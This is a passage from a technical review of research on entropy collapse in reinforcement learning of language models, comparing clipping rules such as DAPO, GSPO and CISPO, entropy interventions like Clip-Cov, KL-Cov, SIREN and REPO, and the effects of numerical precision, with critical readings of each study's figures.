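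| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Raising the upper limit made entropy 30 times as high as in the four-step GRPO run. Pass@64 rose by 2.5 points, but average accuracy fell by one point. On tests of coding and instruction following, which the training data did not cover, both measures were lower than with GRPO.

Entropy was only 0.067 in the run without clipping, which tests DAPO's explanation. If the upper limit alone kept rare tokens from becoming more likely, removing it should have raised entropy more than relaxing it. Entropy was probably low because the run also removed the lower limit, which protects rare tokens. Clip-Higher keeps the lower limit while letting the probability of rewarded tokens rise further.

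Clipping can't be the only cause of entropy collapse. With one optimiser step per batch, every probability ratio is 1 apart from rounding errors, so clipping has practically no effect, but entropy still fell from 0.366 before training to 0.118. More steps per batch lowered entropy under equal clipping limits and raised it under Clip-Higher. They raised the reward on training problems but improved average test accuracy by less than one point.

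Jin and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. The policy samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding its samples tends to make those tokens even more likely. Training only on tokens with non-negative advantages gave an entropy of 0.015, while training only on those with non-positive advantages gave 0.884. Accuracy was similar in the two runs, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

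Training data also affected entropy, which was lower with fewer training problems and usually lower still when the problems were similar. But a model trained on 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

Higher entropy went with more diverse answers, but its link to accuracy was much less consistent. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, −0.13 on AMC 2023 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Holding entropy near its starting value with an adaptive bonus gave 45.4% on the five maths tests, so accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. But another method reached 45.5% with an entropy of 0.017.

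Jin and colleagues also compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the model gave correct answers higher probabilities. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's probabilities became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a penalty on entropy made it worse. The comparison measures how well probabilities separate right from wrong answers, but not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which calibration also requires.

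### GSPO: one ratio per answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the ratio should apply to the whole answer, since the reward does. Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ with their geometric mean,

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \rho_{i,t}\right),$$

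and clips all tokens of an answer together. The exponent $1/|y_i|$ prevents the explosion in variance that makes the full product of ratios unusable. If the ratios in a 3,000-token answer typically differ from 1 by 3% and vary independently, $s_i$ differs from 1 by less than 0.001 in most cases. The clipping limits are correspondingly small, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. For an answer of that length, they let the probability of the whole answer rise by a factor of 3.3 or fall to 0.41 of its old value before clipping begins.

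*VESPO* (2026) points out that the exponent also makes the weight wrong as a correction for off-policy data. An answer that has become 3.3 times as likely should count 3.3 times as much, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0004. Weights this close to 1 have almost no effect, so any advantage of GSPO probably comes from which answers it clips. An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this. It removed the weights but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

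Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens and still learned faster for the same compute. Each update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer, which made individual token ratios jump. GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without the workaround, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models.

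### CISPO: keeping every token's gradient

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, found a different problem with clipping while training its M1 model. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change in reasoning, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the up to 15 remaining updates on the batch. Raising the upper limit, as in DAPO, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

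Its alternative, CISPO, limits the weight on a token's gradient but never sets that gradient to zero:

$$\hat g_{i,t} = \min(\rho_{i,t},\, c)\;\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

With a cap of $c = 4$, a rewarded token whose ratio has reached 1.5 keeps a weight of 1.5, whereas DAPO would give it no gradient. A token with a ratio of 6 gets a weight of 4. The cap bounds the noise from extreme ratios but adds a small bias. PPO's clipping is meant to stop a token from moving further from the old policy, but the cap does not do this. The weights stay bounded without a lower limit because a penalised token's weight shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

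MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's data and reports that CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps. In MiniMax's base model, the words that begin passages of checking and backtracking were rare but present, so training may only have made an existing behavior more common. Yu and colleagues, who saw checking and backtracking appear during training, had described them as entirely new modes of reasoning.

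### The comparison at scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared the three rules as part of a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems. To each run they fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

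where $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_0$ the starting success rate. $A$ is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. Half of the total gain comes by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ means a steeper curve.

In an early comparison, GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's clipping rule, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Khatri and colleagues then built a complete recipe around CISPO and replaced one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In those runs, DAPO's clipping had about the same ceiling as CISPO, within an error margin of 0.02, but was less efficient, with $B = 1.77$ instead of 2.01.

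Rounding errors may explain part of the difference between the two comparisons. The complete recipe computes the network's last layer at higher precision, and Khatri and colleagues found that this especially helps GRPO and DAPO. In the earlier setup, the same change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

DAPO's rule was also hard to tune. Raising the upper limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it, and Khatri and colleagues settled on 0.26. For CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 made no significant difference. GSPO's published limits worked poorly, but limits about ten times as wide worked well, and their exact values mattered little. However, several GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model, the kind for which Zheng and colleagues had reported that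 GSPO improved stability most. Khatri and colleagues found no bug that would explain this. They recommend CISPO, and their evidence supports this, though mainly on reliability and speed rather than a higher ceiling. GSPO is still used, for example in *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents with it on every task.

Some choices debated in earlier papers had little effect at this scale. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all. Changing the group size between 8 and 32 answers also made little difference when the total number of rollouts was fixed. However, leaving out groups whose answers all received the same reward raised the level at which performance plateaued. Khatri and colleagues didn't refill the batch as DAPO does, because they expected refilling to have about the same effect as using a larger batch.

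Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each step, but the larger batch, which gives a less noisy gradient, led to much better results on separate tests throughout training.

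## The Shanghai AI Laboratory study: reward rises as entropy falls

In 2025, Cui, Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and several other universities published *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. The paper reports that accuracy during training is a simple function of policy entropy and stops rising when the entropy runs out. It defends a version of the idea that entropy determines how well a model performs. Two runs with the same entropy but different test results do not fit that idea.

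Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, on maths and programming problems with verifiable rewards. They used GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ (another variant of REINFORCE) and PRIME, which also trains a model to score the intermediate steps of an answer. For each batch, they sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts and dropped silent groups. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so only PPO's usual clipping limited changes to the policy. They claim their result only for training of this kind.

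Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so both changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out problems after every fourth batch, plotted it against policy entropy on the training prompts, and fitted the curve

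$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy and $H$ is entropy. They fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and type of task, and report that these two numbers describe more than 200 measurements closely. At $H = 0$ the exponential is 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of $b - a$.

GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, but changing the training data changed the curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that $a$ and $b$ reflect the model and the data, not the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, which suggests that runs on small models could be used to predict a large model's reward ceiling.

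They also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for code. However, predicting the accuracy at a later step requires the entropy at that step, so only the ceiling, which assumes that entropy goes to zero, can be predicted in advance.

The exponential shape is also hard to test. If entropy falls from 0.4 to 0, the slope of the curve changes by a factor of only 1.5, so a straight line would probably fit almost as well.

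### Why entropy falls

The paper's second contribution is a formula for the change in entropy from one update. It holds for a policy that has a separate logit $z_i$ for every token $i$ in every context. A language model is more complicated, because all contexts share the same weights. The softmax function gives $\partial \pi_j / \partial z_i = \pi_j(\mathbf{1}\{i=j\} - \pi_i)$, and differentiating the entropy $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$ with this gives

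$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\pi_i\,(\ln \pi_i + H).$$

For a small update that changes the logits by $\Delta z_i$, the entropy therefore changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i \pi_i\,(\ln \pi_i + H)\,\Delta z_i = -\mathrm{Cov}_{i \sim \pi}(\ln \pi_i,\, \Delta z_i).$$

The last step holds because the average of $\ln \pi_i$ is $-H$. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens and lowers those of unlikely ones.

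An exact policy gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes the logit of token $i$ by $\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i A_i$, where $A_i$ is the token's advantage. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the policy samples likely tokens more often. For example, a policy might give three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where one token earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the baseline is the expected reward.

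| Rewarded token | Advantages of the three tokens | Logit changes, divided by $\eta$ | Entropy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | +0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099$\eta$ |
| 0.2 | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2 | −0.14, +0.16, −0.02 | +0.066$\eta$ |
| 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 | +0.032$\eta$ |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it. The three changes add up to zero, so if each token were right equally often, entropy would stay the same on average, even though the policy samples the most likely token most often. Entropy falls because a pretrained model's likely choices are right more often than its unlikely ones.

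Cui and colleagues' measurements agree with this. In an on-policy GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive, was largest early in training, and followed a curve similar in shape to the rate of entropy loss. It was higher for easy problems than for hard ones, where the model's preferred answers are less reliable. The abstract calls the match exact, which is too strong. The experiment treated each whole answer as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length, so the measured quantity is not quite the one in the formula.

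*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for separate logits and notes that the expression for a transformer is much more complex. The formula also leaves out clipping, which *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds has its own systematic effect on entropy.

### Two correct answers

The same arithmetic shows why a policy drops correct answers that it could have kept. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2 and the wrong one has −0.8. The logits change by $0.12\eta$, $0.04\eta$ and $-0.16\eta$. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the logit of the more likely one rises by $0.08\eta$ more because the policy samples it three times as often.

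The gap between the two correct answers keeps growing. If their logits are $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $e^{-z_1} - e^{-z_2}$ stays constant in the limit of small steps, and this constant determines where the policy ends up. When accuracy reaches 99%, the two probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.09. With unlimited training, the less likely correct answer's share goes to zero.

This calculation uses the exact gradient, so reducing gradient noise would not prevent the loss. Noise matters when the two answers start out equally likely, because it makes one more likely than the other and training then widens the gap.

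The natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi_i$, so both correct answers gain $0.2\eta$ and their ratio stays at three to one. Entropy still falls, but only because the wrong answer loses probability.

### Why a plain entropy bonus works badly

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds $\beta H$ to the objective. Cui and colleagues tried it and found the coefficient $\beta$ hard to set. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed the entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

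Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined such an explosion in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, which had been stable for Cui and colleagues, and entropy exploded at step 40. On a competition problem, the probabilities for the first token of the answer had become nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the text the model generated was mostly meaningless.

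They attribute this to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. In the simulated robot tasks where entropy bonuses are common, an action has three to six dimensions and a run lasts at most about a thousand steps. A language model chooses among a very large number of tokens, several thousand times in a row.

With a large vocabulary, the entropy bonus can be larger for noise than for a sensible alternative. Suppose the policy is certain of one token and moves 1% of its probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056. If it is spread evenly over 150,000 other tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in that context, entropy rises by 0.175, so the bonus is about three times as large. With a 1% chance of nonsense at each token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing none, and each nonsense token makes the following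 text less predictable.

Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus in three ways. Their method, SIREN, computes entropy only over the most likely tokens, which together make up a set share of the probability, and only at the positions in an answer where this entropy is highest. It also replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance from the entropy at the start of training, which removes the reward for unlimited growth. On five maths tests, SIREN averaged 46.1%, against 44.5% for a plain bonus and 44.2% for Dr. GRPO with no bonus. A plain bonus can be harmless if the coefficient is right, but here it raised the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

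*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. The term gives more weight to tokens the model chose while uncertain. No gradient flows through it, so training does not directly increase entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues instead intervene on a very small number of tokens. They give each token in a batch the score

$$\left(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \bar A\right),$$

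where the bars denote averages over the whole batch. The average of these scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage, which determines the entropy change under the natural policy gradient.

Clip-Cov selects 0.02% of the tokens at random from those with a score between 1 and 5 and removes their gradient. KL-Cov selects the top 0.2% of tokens by score for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model, and penalises changes in their probability relative to the policy that sampled them. Both methods need only a few extra lines of code.

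So few tokens can change the course of entropy because the covariance is a small remainder after much larger terms cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the score averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 3.1 over the top 0.2%. That top group contributes about 0.006 to the overall average, twice the average itself. Without it, the average would be negative and the formula would predict rising entropy. Xu and colleagues likewise say that collapse results from entropy-lowering tokens consistently outweighing the others.

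The highest-scoring tokens appear to be rare tokens in incorrect answers, rather than likely tokens in correct ones. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is minus the policy entropy, so a token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most the entropy. Suppose the entropy is 0.37, about what Jin and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and that advantages average zero. The largest advantage GRPO can give with eight answers is 2.65, so a likely token in a correct answer scores at most 0.98, below Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. A token with probability 0.01 in an incorrect answer with an advantage of −1 scores 4.2. This suggests that both methods mainly stop training from making rare tokens even less likely, much as PPO's lower clipping limit does.

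Cui and colleagues tested the methods with DAPO's maths problems, taking eight optimiser steps per batch and limiting answers to 8,192 tokens. The published averages over seven tests differ from the plain means of the seven scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | 7B, published | 7B, plain mean | 32B, published | 32B, plain mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
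| Raised upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Either way, the methods gain two to three points on the smaller model and four to seven on the larger one. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more unused ability from pretraining, which it can draw on once it explores again. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 21.8% to 36.8%, but the raised clipping limit alone reached 35.6%. KL-Cov stood out more on AIME 2025, where it raised the score from 16.2% to 30.8%, while the raised limit reached only 22.3%. Cui and colleagues report improvements on all benchmarks, yet Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC competition problems at both model sizes. The table also doesn't show how much results vary between repeated training runs.

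When entropy under GRPO had reached its lowest level, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. The covariance penalty may not account for the whole difference, because KL-Cov also removes PPO's clipping, and removing clipping alone raised entropy in the experiments of Jin and colleagues.

Another group, Jiang and colleagues, did not reproduce the gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods to compare them with their own method, SIREN. KL-Cov averaged 44.5%, the same as a plain entropy bonus, and Clip-Cov averaged 43.0%, below the 44.2% of Dr. GRPO. They may have tuned the rival methods less carefully than SIREN, but the original gains at this model size were also small.

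### Why interventions miss

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (ACL 2026), Hao and colleagues offer a general explanation for such results. They derive an approximation for the entropy change that each token causes and find that it depends on four factors. Existing methods adjust only one or two of these, which limits how well they can work.

The covariance formula already shows the problem. If the policy samples token $i$ with advantage $A$, the update changes entropy at that position by

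$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A \left[\pi_i(\ln \pi_i + H) - \sum_j \pi_j^2(\ln \pi_j + H)\right].$$

Rewarding a token with probability 0.2 and an advantage of 1 raises entropy by $0.33\eta$ if the alternatives have probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. If the alternatives are instead 80 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the same reward lowers entropy by $0.39\eta$, because the rewarded token is now the most likely one. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov give the token the same score in both cases because they compare its log-probability with the batch average, whereas the theory uses the average at that position.

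Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, estimates the entropy change for each token and reweights the tokens accordingly. They report that it outperformed existing methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks. They did not test it on tasks without verifiable rewards, and they leave long tasks that use tools to future work.

Practical experience with Clip-Cov is also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from post-training runs, recommends it over a global entropy bonus or a looser clipping limit, but also describes a run where it helped early and answers later became very short. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy swung up and down. In other runs, low entropy accompanied productive sharpening of the model's output distribution.

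### Does falling entropy cause the gain?

The fitted law could hold without any causal link between entropy and reward. Two quantities that change quickly at first and level off at the same rate will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whatever causes the changes. The early figures of 73% and 76% would be expected from any two such quantities.

A better test of the law uses runs in which something other than training time changes the entropy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the model started with an entropy of 0.366 and an accuracy of 20.4%. With GRPO and four optimiser steps per batch, it ended at 0.018 and 45.0%. A curve of the form $-a\,e^H + b$ through these two points has $a = 58$ and $b = 104$ percentage points, so its ceiling, at zero entropy, is 46%. The table compares the curve's predictions with the results of four other runs on the same model and data.

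| Run | Final entropy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps per batch | 0.023 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| One step per batch | 0.118 | 38.8 | 44.1 |
| Upper limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 4.6 | 44.0 |

The curve is uncertain because it was fitted to only two data points, but no plausible adjustment would make its last prediction accurate. It is also off by five percentage points for the run with one step per batch, which is ordinary GRPO with no entropy intervention. Another run used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting value and reached 45.4%, while the curve predicts about 20%.

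The KL-Cov results also suggest that a model doesn't have to give up entropy at a fixed rate to gain accuracy. KL-Cov kept entropy ten times as high as GRPO did and still scored higher. Cui and colleagues report that once they controlled entropy, they saw no relationship between its level and performance. They also caution that the law may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data.

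The ceiling can also change when the model and data stay the same. Khatri and colleagues fitted accuracy against compute instead of entropy, and they raised their ceiling just by computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision.

Training still stops when entropy runs out, because a policy with no entropy produces only silent groups. This is true even if a given amount of entropy doesn't correspond to a given accuracy.

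Lu (2025) suggests in the survey *Entropy Control in LLM-RL* that entropy collapse may be a symptom of poor data, unstable training or flawed rewards. His main evidence is that DeepSeek trained V3.2 without explicit entropy control. But he describes DeepSeek's recipe as including a KL term, which also restrains the policy, so the example doesn't show that training can work without any such restraint.

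Work on entropy minimisation gives the best evidence for a causal effect, but in the opposite direction from what the remedies assume. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains without an answer key, using the negative average token entropy of the model's own answer as the reward, and reports that accuracy rises. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) traces the observation to an earlier study of RLVR on a single training example, which noticed that optimising entropy alone can significantly improve reasoning.

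This works when the model's most probable answer is usually right. Suppose the model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training sharpens them by squaring each and rescaling. The probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the first answer is correct, accuracy rises by 16 points without any information from a verifier, but if the second is correct, accuracy falls by 6 points.

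The scores published by Jiang and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on their five tests when every sampled answer counted, and 39.9% when only the most common answer to each problem counted. If the model always gave its most common answer, it would therefore gain 18.6 points, compared with the 22.9 points that Dr. GRPO gained from verified rewards. Minimising token entropy may gain less, because it favours likely wording over common final answers. Dr. GRPO also raised the score of the most common answer from 39.9% to 48.7%, so on some problems the correct answer must have replaced a wrong one as the most common. A reward for confidence alone gives no reason to expect this.

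## The Apple study: clipping, rounding errors and entropy

Cui and colleagues' entropy formula leaves out clipping and assumes a separate logit for every token in every context. In March 2026, researchers at Apple published *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, which drops the assumption of separate logits. It also examines how much of the entropy collapse comes from the clipping rule and from how training software rounds numbers.

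Most of the experiments use Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The model writes Python code, sees the output or error message, and continues for up to 30 turns in training and 50 in evaluation. The training reward is the share of automatic tests passed, but a task counts as solved in evaluation only if all its tests pass. The researchers trained on 90 tasks and evaluated on 168 normal and 417 harder ones. They also trained on 563 competition maths problems and tested on AIME 2024 and 2025. They ran each setting three times.

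### The theorem and the clipping bound

Let $g$ be the gradient of expected reward at one context, and $h$ the gradient of the entropy there. After a small step of size $\alpha$, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx \alpha\, g \cdot h.$$

Entropy falls when the weight change that raises reward also lowers entropy. This is true of a transformer as well as a policy with separate logits. But the theorem counts only the update from that one context. A language model uses the same weights in every context, so updates from other contexts also change the entropy.

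The researchers then assume that the scores of different tokens are at right angles to each other, which gives them a formula like that of Cui and colleagues. The assumption can't be exactly true, because the scores average to zero and so have to cancel, which nonzero vectors at right angles can't do.

The result for clipping is a bound on the entropy at one position:

$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \;\le\; H_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}.$$

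With both limits at 0.2, the largest possible rise followed by the largest possible fall leaves $1.2 \times 0.8 = 96\%$ of the original entropy. With DAPO's upper limit of 0.28, the result is 102%. The researchers think this asymmetry is why DAPO preserves entropy.

The bound assumes that the ratio for every token in the vocabulary stays within the limits. Clipping encourages this but does not enforce it, and it applies only to tokens the policy sampled. Even where the bound holds, clipping can slow a collapse without preventing it, because ten batches that each lower entropy by 20% leave only 11% of the original entropy.

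### How rounding shifts the clipping limits

Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but keeps only two or three significant digits. Tokens with probabilities between 0.03% and 1.8% have log-probabilities between −8 and −4, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/32 apart.

Training programs often compute log-probabilities at 32-bit precision and then round them. Hugging Face Accelerate, a widely used library, does this by default when it uses FSDP2 to spread training over several processors. The algorithm then computes the importance ratio from two rounded log-probabilities.

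Suppose a rewarded token's probability rises from 0.0105 to 0.0125. The true ratio is 1.19, just below the usual clipping limit of 1.2. The log-probabilities are −4.556 and −4.382, which round to −4.5625 and −4.375. Their difference is 0.1875, so the computed ratio is $e^{0.1875} = 1.206$, and clipping removes the token's gradient before the true ratio reaches the limit.

Rounding errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but they don't cancel after exponentiation. An error of +0.03 in the logarithm multiplies the ratio by 1.0305 and an error of −0.03 multiplies it by 0.9704, and the average of these two factors is slightly more than 1. The measured ratio is therefore too high on average, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. This is the opposite of DAPO's correction and tends to lower entropy.

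The researchers found this pattern when they counted clipped tokens in a DAPO run. But by their own formula, the average bias is only about 0.008% for the token in the example, which is like lowering the limit from 1.2 to 1.1999. The random error in a single ratio is typically 1.3%, more than 100 times as large, and should push tokens across both limits. The theorem predicts the direction of the pattern but doesn't explain why it was large enough to measure.

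Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. A different rounding error, in the gradient of the softmax function, affected 30 to 40% of tokens but mattered much less, because it occurs only when a token's probability is above about 0.9999999 and its gradient is therefore close to zero.

### Float16

Float16 also uses 16 bits, but three more of them are for precision and fewer are for range. Its rounding errors are therefore eight times smaller, though developers have to scale the gradients to keep them within range. The Apple researchers adopted the format after Qi and colleagues (2025) reported better reinforcement learning results with it.

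Float16 also produced a much smaller mismatch than bfloat16 between the fast program that generates the rollouts and the training program that computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities, so rollouts that count as on-policy are slightly off-policy. In the Apple setup, the importance ratio does not correct for this because the training program recomputes the old probabilities itself.

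DAPO's entropy on AppWorld had previously collapsed in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it rose rapidly when the researchers used both float16 and unrounded log-probabilities. They suggest that some collapses reported earlier may have been artefacts of numerical precision. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that a more precise last layer especially helped GRPO and DAPO.

However, the reversal required both changes, so it doesn't show how much the clipping bias contributed. That bias also can't explain every loss of entropy. RLOO, trained strictly on-policy with one step per batch, has no ratios to clip, and the rounded outputs had no measurable effect on it, but it still lost 36% of its entropy on AppWorld with the larger model.

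### REPO and ADAPO

The researchers also propose two ways to control entropy directly. The first, regulated entropy policy optimization (REPO), changes the advantage of each token according to its probability. In the version they tested, REPO-R, the new advantage is

$$A'_t = A - \zeta\,|A|\,\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, the largest value allowed, a token with probability 0.01 gets an advantage of 1.23 instead of 1 in a correct answer, and −0.77 instead of −1 in an incorrect one. The advantage of a token with probability 0.9 barely changes. REPO-R thus rewards rare tokens more in correct answers and punishes them less in incorrect ones. It does not change silent groups, because their advantage is zero.

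A variant without the factor $|A|$ is equivalent, on average, to a plain entropy bonus. It uses only the log-probability of the sampled token, whereas an exact bonus takes a lot of memory because it requires the whole next-token distribution at every position.

The strength $\zeta$ adapts during training. The program measures entropy at the start, then doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below that level and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy stays too high, $\zeta$ becomes negative and lowers entropy. Adapting $\zeta$ addresses a problem described in *What Broke & Why*, in which no constant entropy bonus worked because the pressure towards collapse varied during training.

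ADAPO applies the same idea to DAPO's upper clipping limit. It raises the limit by 5% when entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32. Starting from 0.28, the limit can reach the top of the range in three adjustments and the bottom in seven.

The table shows the average percentage of AppWorld tasks completed and the change in entropy at the best checkpoint. LOOP is GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

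| Algorithm | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 8B, entropy | 32B, normal | 32B, harder | 32B, entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOOP | 40 | 19 | −53% | 66 | 45 | −60% |
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | −64% | 67 | 46 | −57% |
| GRPO, adaptive entropy bonus | 48 | 26 | −6% | 71 | 49 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49 | 25 | −9% | 73 | 54 | +7% |
| DAPO | 51 | 28 | +40% | 73 | 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53 | 30 | −2% | 78 | 58 | +102% |
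| GSPO | 56 | 32 | +2% | 69 | 51 | −14% |
| RLOO | 53 | 32 | +4% | 77 | 61 | −36% |

The study's headline AppWorld scores, 79% on normal tasks and 71% on harder ones, were the highest published at the time. They came from RLOO with float16, not REPO or ADAPO, and were the best results from three runs. The average on the harder tasks was ten points lower.

ADAPO came close to RLOO with the larger model, which is useful because strictly on-policy training has to wait for new rollouts after every update. The evidence for REPO-R's particular formula is weaker, because REPO-R did about as well as an ordinary entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient on the smaller model, and its lead on the larger model was within the variation between runs.

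The maths results point the other way. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the more entropy an algorithm added, the lower it scored:

| Algorithm | Entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | +28% | 53 | 39 |
| GRPO | +40% | 51 | 36 |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49 | 35 |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46 | 34 |
| DAPO | +519% | 43 | 31 |

Plain GRPO didn't collapse here, so a controller had no collapse to correct. REPO-R and ADAPO also didn't keep entropy near its starting value. With the smaller model, GRPO lost 47% of its entropy, but all the algorithms scored within four points of each other on AIME 2024 and within two on AIME 2025. The researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on these same tests, which makes small differences even less reliable.

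### Does entropy during training cause higher accuracy?

The Apple researchers report that accuracy depends more on entropy over the whole run than on entropy at the end. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps scored about the same, while runs with low entropy throughout scored lower. This is plausible because a policy can only learn from answers it samples during training.

The paper's main evidence is a plot comparing each checkpoint's test accuracy with the total entropy up to that point. Entropy is never negative, so this total grows with every step, and accuracy usually grows during training too. The two would be correlated even if entropy had no effect. Comparing different algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of entropy either, because they differ in other ways. RLOO, for example, also avoids the errors that come from reusing rollouts.

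Comparing GRPO with REPO-R, which adds only entropy control, is a better test. On AppWorld, REPO-R scored three to eight points higher than GRPO, so entropy control probably helped there. On maths, REPO-R scored at most two points higher with the smaller model and one or two points lower with the larger one, so the benefit did not carry over.

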